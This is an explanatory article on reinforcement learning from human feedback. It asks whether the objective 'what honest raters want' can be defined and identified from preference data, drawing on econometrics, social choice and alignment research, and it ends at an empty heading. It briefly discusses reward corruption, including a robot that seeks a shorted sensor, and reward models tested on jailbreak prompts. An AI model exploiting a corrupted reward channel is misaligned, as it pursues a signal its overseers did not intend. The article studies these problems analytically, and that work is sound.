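# Training objectives defined over honest sources that nobody can identify

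## Sources, reward models and identification

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. A developer shows raters two or more replies to the same request, records which reply each rater prefers, and adjusts the system to give more replies of the preferred kind. The sources of the feedback are the people or accounts that supply these judgements, whether paid raters or ordinary users.

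Some raters click without reading or hand the work to a chatbot, and a company or political group could pay others to push the system in a direction it likes. Developers therefore usually want the system to follow only the honest sources, meaning those whose feedback ought to count. But the data contain only answers, with no labels showing which raters are honest, and dishonest raters have no reason to identify themselves.

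The objective "do what the honest raters want" is therefore defined over a group whose members nobody can identify. Whether a developer can train towards it depends on what they can determine about that group from the raters' answers. Stating this precisely requires some concepts from statistics and econometrics.

### How comparisons train a system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The developer first fine-tunes a language model on good replies that people have written. Raters then compare pairs of the model's replies, and the developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a numerical score. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its replies score highly. Raters compare replies because comparing is easier than writing. For example, most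 people can say which of two letters of condolence is better, although few could write the ideal one.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of replies A and B, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring reply about a 73% chance, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training the reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Because the formula contains only the difference between scores, comparisons cannot determine the scores themselves. Adding ten points to every reply's score would leave the predicted choices unchanged.

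The reinforcement-learning stage has a brake in it. Reward models are imperfect, and a system that chases high scores without limit tends to find replies that score well and read badly. Developers therefore maximise the expected score minus a penalty, which is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the new system and the one they started from. The system that solves this problem gives each reply a probability proportional to

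(its starting probability) × exp(its score / τ).

The system stays close to its starting point when τ is large, and the scores mostly determine its behaviour when τ is small. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model, but it fits the same Bradley–Terry formula to the same comparisons, so any flaws in those comparisons affect it too.

For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can often replace the raters. Liu and colleagues regard such checkable rewards as a complement to human feedback, because no checker scores tone or helpfulness. Leading developers still collect comparisons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) mentions workers the company engages through data platforms for "preference selection", and the company's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data as part of the training corpus.

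### Who is answering

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from internal documents that hundreds of contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of candidate replies. Cox's follow-up article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), covers projects that can include more than ten thousand contractors, several of whom were fired for letting AI do the work. One person who had rated replies for various AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst reply. Contractors who check others' work are not allowed to use AI-detection software, because their instructions describe it as unreliable, so they look for repeated words, odd punctuation and suspiciously fast work.

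A 2023–24 programme for training Google's AI had similar trouble. Futurism, citing documents obtained by *Inc.*, reported that contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and text from GPT models, and in many cases still got paid. Even when an account has been vetted, the person answering may not be the one who passed the screening. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in European accounts for AI training work.

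The share of unreliable raters varies from job to job and can exceed half. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compared people and language models at deciding whether "they" means one person or several, had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowdworkers (56.1%). The sample is small, and inattention is a milder fault than sabotage, but the result is enough to show that the assumption that most raters are honest needs defending.

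A developer also cannot count on filtering out the bad answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reviews countermeasures such as blocking copy-and-paste or showing the task as an image, and concludes that they reduce AI-assisted answers without eliminating them. Comparing raters with one another may even backfire. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean gave texts from 14 political science studies to 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd coders. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and considerably more often than the crowd coders did. On these tasks, a developer who discarded raters for disagreeing with careful humans would discard crowd workers before chatbots. The result may carry over only partly to judging which reply is better, because sorting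 texts into categories is more rule-bound.

The basic Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent any of this, because it gives every rater the same r. Statisticians have extended it with a reliability parameter β for each rater, so that the chance of preferring A to B becomes σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). A rater with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a large β almost always picks the higher-scoring reply. The extension helps model carelessness, but using the same β for every topic describes a person only crudely, especially someone with an agenda.

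When raters differ, a reward model fits an average of their judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work this out for raters whose judgement shifts under stress, and the same arithmetic applies to raters who differ in honesty. If the deviations are independent and centred on a stable preference, they behave like noise and their effect shrinks as answers accumulate, but a persistent bias in one direction remains however many answers the developer collects.

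### Meaning, identification and estimation

A developer who asks for the reply that honest raters prefer may get no satisfactory answer because the phrase has no definite meaning. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The rater may be honest, but it is hard to say what they want from a greeting. In the same dataset, the median rater gave clearly conflicting scores to more than half of the near-identical pairs they rated. The choice of whom to count also matters. In a second dataset, on harmful prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Even with stable preferences, collecting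 more answers cannot settle whether the target is an average over people, the view of some subgroup or a compromise, so somebody has to decide. Nor can it settle what makes a source honest, which is itself in dispute.

If the phrase does have a definite meaning, the next question is identification, or whether unlimited data of the kind the developer collects would fix the target's value. The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the term "identifiability" in 1949 for the limits on inference "even from an infinite number of observations". Basse and Bojinov (2020) quote these words in *A general theory of identification* and add that identification analysis explains "what" one can learn from data, while statistical inference explains "how" to learn it. Accordingly, Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, first supposes that the researcher knows the exact distribution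 the data come from, then asks what follows about the quantity of interest.

Estimation deals with the shortfall between that ideal and real life, where data and computing time are finite. A target that unlimited data would fix may still need more answers than anyone can afford, or a calculation too slow to finish. A larger budget helps here, and only here. Take a reply that raters score from 0 to 100, with an average score of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and two accounts of where the scores come from:

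- Raters report what they think, and their average opinion of the reply is 70.
- Somebody pays every rater to add 20 points, and their average opinion is 50.

With 100 scores, the standard error of the average is one point. With a million, it is a hundredth of a point, and the developer knows very precisely that the average score is 70. But both accounts predicted that average, so collecting more scores does not narrow the 20-point gap between them. It would not settle whose opinion counts either.

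### Equivalent accounts and the identified set

Econometricians call two such accounts observationally equivalent. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, define this to mean that both accounts assign the same probability to practically every possible observation. This standard is stricter than the one in the title of the political science study above, where Nakamura and colleagues mean that humans and language models agree at similar rates and have difficulty with the same texts. A quantity is identified if all observationally equivalent accounts give it the same value.

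Basse and Bojinov put this in a general form that needs no particular statistical model. In slightly simplified notation, let S be the collection of all accounts of the world that the developer's assumptions allow. Each account s implies a distribution of observable data, D(s), and a value of the target, T(s). If the distribution actually observed is D*, then

identified set = all values T(s) for accounts s in S with D(s) = D*.

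If the set contains a single value, the data and the assumptions identify the target. If it contains several values but excludes others, the target is what *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) calls partially identified. If it contains every conceivable value, the developer has learned nothing about the target.

Some failures of identification do no harm. For example, adding ten points to every reply's Bradley–Terry score produces an observationally equivalent account, so the scores have no unique value. But the trained system depends only on the differences between scores, which are the same in all the equivalent accounts. A failure of identification matters when equivalent accounts imply different values for what the developer wants to know, such as the raters' average opinion in the payments example.

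To shrink an identified set, a developer has to change one of its two ingredients, and repeating the same collection changes neither. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) states that no amount of extra sampling under the same protocol can separate equivalent explanations. Observing something new can separate them. In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) built a set of simulated worlds in which a hidden factor influences both who gets a treatment and how they fare. A plain comparison of treated and untreated people then mixes the treatment's effect with the hidden factor's. The researchers kept each world and its true effect fixed and varied only which extra variables an analyst could see. Recording the hidden factor, or a random nudge towards treatment, was enough to identify the effect under the benchmark's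 assumptions. For a developer with raters, the counterpart might be a record of which account gave which answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets do not reliably include one.

Identification also depends on assumptions, which are dangerously easy to make. Molinari recalls that Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl warned in 1950 against the temptation to specify a model so that the interesting quantities are identifiable. If a developer assumes that nine in ten raters are honest because that assumption yields an answer, the answer is only as credible as the assumption.

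### Sixty per cent for A

A small example shows most of the difficulty. A system can give reply A or reply B to a request. Enough raters have compared the two to make sampling error negligible, and 60% of answers favour A. Each rater answered once, anonymously. A minority of the raters are dishonest, but nobody knows how many there are, who they are or which reply most of them chose.

Write α for the honest share of the raters, which is more than one half, h for the fraction of honest raters who favour A, and d for the fraction of dishonest raters who answer A. Then

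0.60 = αh + (1 − α)d.

The developer observes the left-hand side. All three quantities on the right are unknown.

Standard training proceeds without identifying α, h or d. A Bradley–Terry model reproduces a 60% preference with a score difference of ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. If the two replies started out equally likely and τ is 0.1, the odds that the optimised system gives reply A rather than B are 1.5 to the tenth power, or roughly 58 to 1, so it gives A about 98% of the time. The result is the same for every combination of α, h and d that produces the 60% preference, including any in which the honest raters prefer B.

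For some data, the equation alone would determine h. If every rater had chosen A, all the honest raters would have chosen it too, so h would be 1. At 60%, knowing that the dishonest raters are a minority rules out only values of h up to 0.2, and a tighter limit on their share would narrow the range further. The developer wants to know whether most of the honest raters favour A, which means whether h exceeds one half, and values on both sides of one half still fit the data.

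## What the phrase "what honest raters want" refers to

In the 60% example, h stood for the fraction of honest raters who favour A. Using that letter assumes that there is a fact about who is honest, and that each honest rater favours one reply or the other. For n sources in general, the target has the form

T = F(w₁, …, wₙ; H),

where wᵢ is what source i wants, H is the set of honest sources, and F is a rule that combines the wishes of H's members into one thing to train towards. The developer observes neither the wishes nor H, and data can reveal them only if they exist. H has no members until somebody says what honesty means, and a rater with no opinion about a reply has no wish to combine with the others.

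### Sincerity and agreement

In the everyday sense, a source is honest if their answer matches what they prefer. This definition excludes the rater who told Cox about deliberately picking the worst reply. It includes people no developer wants to follow, such as someone who wants help poisoning a neighbour's dog and ranks the replies sincerely. It also excludes people who are doing the job the developer hired them for, such as a rater who hates bullet points but rewards them because the guidelines say so.

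A developer could instead count sources as honest when they get the answers right. This works for arithmetic, but in matters of preference the right answer is whatever the honest raters want, so T and H are each needed to find the other. Checking raters against each other does not help. If a group counts as honest when all its members agree with the group's majority, then in the 60% example both the raters who chose A and the raters who chose B pass. Picking the larger group gives a unique answer, but it replaces "what honest raters want" with "what most raters said", so anyone who bought 60% of the answers would count as honest.

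Developers usually avoid this circularity by supplying some answers themselves. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes two common checks: comparing raters' labels with "gold-standard" labels from the system's designers, and measuring how well the raters agree with one another. Gold labels give H a definite membership, but they make the designers' opinion the standard. Agreement scores don't remove the circularity, and they miss any bias that the raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if stressful working conditions push everyone's judgement in the same direction, the raters will still agree.

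### Three jobs a rater might have

A rater may also count as honest because of their role, regardless of their answers. Coyne argues that developers have three different roles in mind and often don't say which one they mean.

In the extension model, raters stand in for designers who have no time to judge every reply, and the designers can overrule them freely. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early system trained with RLHF. OpenAI's researchers wrote "we are aligning to our preferences", and they tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In the evidence model, raters tell the designers something they don't know, either a fact, such as whether a claim is true, or what the public thinks. Anthropic's researchers came close to this in 2022, when they let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not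 filter them by agreement, although they banned a few for very poor work. In the authority model, raters settle the question because of who they are, like a small legislature. Coyne thinks a lone crowdworker lacks this standing, but a random or representative group could have it if the designers consent.

| What the raters are for | Whom to recruit | What dissent from the designers means | Suitable check |
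|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who reproduce the designers' choices | An error to correct | Gold labels or agreement between raters |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | A reason for the designers to think again | Agreement between raters |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Part of the spread of opinion | Neither |
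| Authority | A random, representative sample | A decision to respect | Neither |

A nurse who rates replies about mixing painkillers with alcohol might prefer a blunt warning to the gentle one that the designers like. If her job is to extend their judgement, she is a source of error and they should retrain or drop her. If they want evidence about medical facts, they should keep her and drop most of the other raters. If they want to know what the public thinks, she is one member of the public among many, and slightly unusual because of her training. If the raters have the authority to decide, she counts only if the selection procedure drew her. She is equally sincere in every case, so the designers cannot decide whether to include her based on sincerity alone.

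The role criterion is practical because a contract or a sampling list can define H without anyone looking at the answers. But such a list names accounts, which people can sell. A rater's role also affects what the rater wants. InstructGPT's labellers were asked to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but their instructions didn't specify whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgement. Coyne expects raters given such instructions to answer different questions, and suspects that this partly explains why they so often disagree.

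Combining roles can make things worse. A company that chooses "representatives of the public" for their agreement with its designers removes the independence that would have given them authority. It may also appear to shift responsibility for the system's behaviour onto the public while keeping control. Coyne accepts that some combinations are coherent. For instance, if the designers themselves want to follow community standards, raters who extend that wish should follow those standards too.

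### Finding the user through causal history

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has proposed PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), which defines the person an AI should serve by their place in the AI's causal history. The proposal is meant for a future AI built on a particular theory of agents, and the user never has to tell the AI what they prefer.

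Such an AI would hold hypotheses about the physical world and about the outputs of programs, and it would treat people and other agents as programs. To test whether a program is running somewhere, it would work out whether the world would look different if the program's output were different. Similarly, it would conclude that Alice affects Bob if a change in her behaviour would change what he observes. The protocol then has three steps.

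1. **Detect the precursors.** A precursor is any agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, gives as examples the person who pressed the start button, their cat, which could have gnawed through the power cable, and distant aliens who could have invaded long ago.
2. **Classify them to find the user.** In the version in Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the user is the agent in a short, tight causal loop with the AI when it starts up. The user reads everything the AI prints on a terminal, for example, while a camera shows the AI much of what the user does. If a hypothesis about the world contains no such agent, or more than one, the AI discards the hypothesis.
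3. **Assist the user.** The AI infers the user's utility function (a score for how much the user wants each outcome) from the period before the AI could influence them, and then maximises it. Since later behaviour does not count, the AI gains nothing by manipulating the user's tastes.

The last step requires a way to read wishes off behaviour. Kosoy's rule gives each candidate utility function U a probability proportional to

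2^(−K(U)) / P(U),

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U, and P(U) is the chance that randomly chosen behaviour would satisfy U at least as well as the person did. The rule therefore favours simple goals that the person achieved better than chance.

In Soto's example, Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. Suppose the basket offers ten kinds of produce, half of them red, and that naming a colour takes 3 bits. Four random picks would all be red with probability 1/16, so "pick red things" gets a weight of 2⁻³ divided by 1/16, which is 2. "Pick exactly these four, in this order" fits her behaviour more closely, and random picks would match it only once in 10,000 tries. But it takes about 13.3 bits to describe, so its weight is 1. The simpler wish is twice as probable, and after ten red picks it would be 128 times as probable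 as the exact list of all ten.

Someone's behaviour may still not uniquely determine what they want. Kosoy expects an agent's goals to be inferred almost perfectly only if the agent already pursues them almost perfectly, and such an agent needs no help. For anyone less capable, mistakes about what they want might cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater skill. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function up to small local differences, but an added note says that the conjecture is false as stated, although other versions might be true.

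Soto further objected in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* that people's past behaviour is full of biases and civilisational quirks, and that an AI that built them into its goal could have a lasting effect on the future. Soto also thinks the test for running programs looks unreliable. If one program searches for a contradiction in a formal system and another tries to show that the system is consistent, each program's result settles the other's, so the world could appear to contain both when only one is running.

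Soto worries mainly about the second step. An AI that prefers simple hypotheses may come to believe that it is in a simulation and mistake the simulation's operator for its user. Ruling out such hypotheses means searching a vast space for them, which may be as hard as the original problem.

Kosoy replied that lock-in was not a meaningful concern, and that the test can distinguish a room with a person in it from a single yes-or-no result because the room involves many more computations. Kosoy also argued that a convincing simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can see, including the user's reactions to it. The operator therefore cannot loosen the loop between the AI and the real user, and if the operator forms an equally tight loop, the hypothesis contains two users and the AI discards it. Kosoy acknowledged that a simulation might contain only a rough copy of the user, which the AI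 would not recognise as an agent. This answers the simplest version of Soto's worry, but the argument is informal and Kosoy still hopes to turn it into a theorem.

PreDCA would be hard to apply to ten thousand contractors because Kosoy assumes a single user and leaves the extension to groups to the reader. The proposal does show that a criterion of legitimacy need not depend on the content of people's answers or on their job titles. Opening new accounts after the AI starts cannot change who its user was. But a thief who switches on a stolen system and sits down at the terminal seems to qualify as its user just as well as the owner would.

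### Whether raters have wishes to report

All four criteria concern H. The wishes raise a separate difficulty, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people score items from 0 to 100. They found pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were (36%). The PRISM figure is much lower than the median rater's rate, which was over half. If the two figures cover the same people, the raters who contributed the most pairs must have been much more consistent than the rest.

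In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, the reply and the AI model were exactly the same both times. The researchers sorted these by likely cause:

- 25 were non-attitudes, like the three wildly different scores for an exchange of greetings.
- 14 were preferences that the rater seemed to have constructed on the spot. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive.
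- Four looked like mistakes in doing the task.
- One looked like a real opinion that had not settled.

The sample contains only cases in which the scores conflicted, so the 57% figure does not apply to ratings in general. The categories also depend partly on content. For example, a large difference in scores on a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about.

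Wording also affected the ratings. In 47 of 281 PluriHarms comparisons between prompts with the same meaning, the harm scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave the maximum score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to an equivalent request in different technical language.

The errors are also mostly in one direction. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, which is why removing the most inconsistent raters reversed so many majority verdicts. Some of this gap may be mechanical, since a person who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, the filter leaves a stricter set of raters, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether this would improve a reward model.

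They also accept that many raters have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. Even an unstable preference can be usable. If a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A. But for the greeting, there may be no wᵢ. A rater who has no preference between two greetings cannot answer sincerely if required to pick one.

### Honest people and honest answers

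A person's preferences may also depend on their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk replace the single score r(A) in the Bradley–Terry formula with r(A | s), where s is the rater's state, including their mood and attention. A rater who prefers a measured reply in the morning may prefer a more emotional one after hours of reading distressing material. Both answers are sincere, and somebody has to decide which one expresses what the rater wants. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but reports no measurements of actual raters. Most public evidence of strain from this kind of work comes from content moderation rather than from comparing chatbot replies.

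This makes it awkward to label a whole person honest or dishonest, and the honest share α depends on whether the developer counts people or answers. Suppose 90 honest raters give 50 answers each and 10 dishonest raters give 500 each. Then α is 90% if the developer counts people and 47% if the developer counts answers. Now suppose every rater is honest except about one company's products, which are the subject of 2% of their answers, and the company pays them for those answers. Then 98% of the answers are honest, but no rater is honest throughout, and the developer has no honest answers about those products.

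Ordinary reward-model training uses answers regardless of who gave them, so the share of honest answers to similar requests matters for a given request. Sincerity is therefore most naturally assessed answer by answer, while an authorised role belongs to a person, because people hold contracts and are selected for panels.

### When honest raters disagree

Even with a definite H and stable wishes, the developer needs the rule F. Standard training supplies one without anyone having to choose it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as who the rater is. It proves that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average chance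 of beating another reply. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give each reply any score.

Suppose every rater in the 60% example is honest, and add a third reply, C, that they all rank below B. Sixty per cent rank the replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Average |
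|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters rank A first, and A beats each of the others head to head, but B has the highest average. The Bradley–Terry model that best fits these comparisons scores B about 0.31 points above A. With equal starting probabilities and τ = 0.1, the optimised system gives B about 95% of the time. When the same raters, with the same preferences between A and B, compared only those two, the system gave A about 98% of the time.

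A voting rule is Condorcet consistent if an option that beats every rival head to head always wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the lack of Condorcet consistency among the defects that RLHF inherits from Borda.

The winner also depends on which replies the developer chooses to compare. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines a reply's Borda score relative to the distribution of replies it is compared with. In this example, A regains first place if C makes up less than a fifth of those replies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on the sampling scheme, the model of how people choose and the loss function (the measure of error that training minimises).

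Changing the loss function can change the voting rule, and *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs losses that correspond to several classical rules. The voting rule also depends on how the developer collects labels. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Each pair then has one recorded winner, so there is no 60–40 split to average.

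Borda counting also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of utility from seeing this information and 20% gain ten. Showing it raises average utility by 1.2 points, but four in five comparisons go against it. If the minority gained only two points each, showing it would lower average utility by 0.4 points, and the comparisons would be the same.

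The data cannot distinguish these accounts, yet they lead to opposite recommendations, even though every rater is honest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that unlimited comparisons cannot always identify even the order of the replies by average utility. The order learned from comparisons does match the order by average utility when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every reply.

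*The Sign Estimator* (2025) finds a related distortion in a model where each rater weighs the features of a reply differently. Standard training multiplies each rater's weights by a factor that depends on p(1 − p), where p is the rater's chance of choosing one reply over the other. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a rater who is undecided and about 0.05 for one who is 95% sure, confident raters count for less than uncertain ones.

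Disagreement can come from the instructions as well as from the raters' values. Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a system into giving a harmful reply. A model trained only on the harmlessness data gave the harmful reply the higher score for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1% for one trained on both. The raters could all have been honest, because the combined data pooled answers to two different questions. The researchers also propose a reward model that estimates a spread of scores for each reply, which can expose some of this disagreement but does not determine whose view should prevail.

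### Versions with a definite meaning

The instruction "do what the honest raters want" has no definite meaning on its own, because it leaves both H and F open. Defining the honest raters as those who agree with one another does not help, since several groups can meet that definition. Appealing to sincerity does not help either on questions where people have no stable preference. PreDCA might pick out a definite user, but only if its unfinished mathematics works, and it does not yet include a method for combining the wishes of a group.

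Some narrower versions of the phrase are definite. "The reply that these five designers would choose by majority vote after reading both" specifies the people, the question and the rule, and a developer could find the answer by asking them. "The reply that most members of a randomly drawn panel choose" is definite even if some members have no real opinion, because it refers to what they choose rather than what they want. The developer still has to make sure that the panel members make the choices themselves.

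"The reply that most sincere raters prefer" is definite too, provided the raters have stable preferences between the two replies and the developer has said which raters to count. Nobody needs to know which raters are sincere. Medical statisticians, for example, study the effect of a treatment on people who would take it only if assigned to it, though they usually can't tell who those people are. But a definite target can still be unidentified, as h is in the 60% example.

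## Why feedback alone cannot separate values from dishonesty

In the 60% example, the developer knew that most of the raters were honest, which ruled out values of h up to 0.2. Without that knowledge, h could be anything from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the honest raters are the 40% who chose B, and 1 if they are the 60% who chose A. Richer data alone do not help, because the same problem arises with a single rater who answers as many questions as the developer likes.

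### One rater and a minus sign

Suppose a rater called Maya has scores r and answers sincerely. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she picks A over B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). Now suppose her real scores are −r and she reverses every answer. She prefers A with probability σ(r(B) − r(A)) but reports the opposite, so she picks A with probability 1 − σ(r(B) − r(A)), which also equals σ(r(A) − r(B)). If r(A) is one point above r(B), she picks A 73% of the time in both cases. A developer who trains on her answers will give her what she wants in the first case but the opposite in the second.

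The same ambiguity appears in models that let a rater's reliability β be negative. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates scores and reliabilities together, without gold-standard questions, and lets β range from 1 for an ideal rater down to −1 for an adversary. The predicted choice between two items A and B depends only on β(r(A) − r(B)), where r is an item's score. Reversing the sign of every score and every β therefore leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

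*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) credits *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) with recognising this problem, and proves how much the choices do reveal. Its theorem assumes that a chain of comparisons links all the items, and that enough shared comparisons link all the raters who don't answer at random. Unlimited data then determine the items' scores and the raters' reliabilities except for an added constant, a common scale and the sign. The constant doesn't matter and the developer can fix the scale by convention, but the sign decides whether the system does what honest raters want or the opposite.

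The data can therefore sort raters into opposing camps without showing which camp is honest. If Maya picks A 73% of the time and Ben picks it 27% of the time, the model allows two explanations. Either A is better and Ben reverses his answers, or B is better and Maya reverses hers. Both raters could also be sincere and have opposite tastes, but the model excludes this because it uses the same r for everyone.

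A similar problem arose in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), where language models write questions, answer them and criticise each other's answers. An answer that survives criticism may mean that the question was easy or that the critic missed a real error. These explanations require opposite changes to the estimated abilities of the question writer and the critic, so the researchers gave up estimating the models' abilities to write, answer and criticise together.

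### Mirror worlds

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a more general result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, an agent moves between states, and each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. The agent sees only C_s(R(s)), where the corruption function C_s can change the true reward to any other value. For a chatbot, a state could be a kind of reply, and the corruption could be whatever dishonest raters do to that reply's score.

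They measure performance by regret, which is the true reward a policy misses compared with the best policy for the world it is in. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, then no policy's worst-case regret is less than half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with its mirror image:

1. For a world with rewards R and corruption C, define a mirror world with rewards 1 − R(s) and corruption C_s(1 − x).
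2. The agent observes C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) in the mirror world, which is C_s(R(s)), exactly as before. It therefore behaves the same way in both worlds.
3. If the policy collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the first world, it collects t − G in the mirror world.
4. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the first world. The most that any policy could collect in the mirror world is then t − m.
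5. The policy's regret is M − G in the first world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more.

M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the first world, so the theorem follows from choosing the world where this gap is largest.

Suppose a system gives reply A or reply B on each of 100 occasions, and each reply is worth 0 or 1. Raters score A at 1 and B at 0. Always giving A has no regret if the raters are honest, but a regret of 100 if they reversed the true values. Giving A 70 times has a regret of 30 if they are honest and 70 if they reversed the values. Tossing a coin, which ignores the scores, has an expected regret of 50 in both cases, and no strategy can guarantee less.

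Everitt and colleagues describe a house robot that receives the maximum reward signal when it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. Avoiding the shower seems sensible to us because we know about water and electronics. The robot has only its reward signal, which is equally consistent with a world where showering is good and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt. The researchers did not find their theorem surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true rewards. They took it as a reason to state precisely what kinds of corruption are possible.

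### Values and ways of choosing

The two Mayas differ in what they want and in how they turn it into answers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study the same two parts of behaviour in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call anything that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner. A person's planner includes their skill and biases, and a rater's would also include their honesty.

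Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer already knows exactly how a person behaves in every situation, and call this behaviour π. A planner p and a reward function R explain the behaviour if p(R) = π. Every reward function can explain the behaviour, because one possible planner produces π whatever R is. By the mirror-world theorem, an AI that maximises a reward function inferred this way could incur at least half the worst possible regret.

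Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. One is that all the rewards can be shifted or rescaled, which is harmless. The other is that several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal in one environment, but observers can tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in enough other environments. This fails when the agent may be irrational in unknown ways, because the observer can attribute its behaviour in each new environment to its planner rather than its rewards.

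An obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and show that some useless explanations are very short:

- The planner always produces π, and the reward is always zero.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
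- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

Each of these explanations requires little more than a description of the policy π. A sensible explanation cannot be much shorter, because it also has to produce π. Suppose the sensible explanation consists of a planner p and a reward function R, and let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. Then −p and −R produce the same behaviour as p and R, and their description is only two minus signs longer.

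Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation is much longer than the useless ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much irrelevant numbers affect the price someone will pay, and why they seem to affect it more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, between cultures and within them, so knowing π is not enough to tell which explanation is sensible.

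### Replies to the simplicity argument

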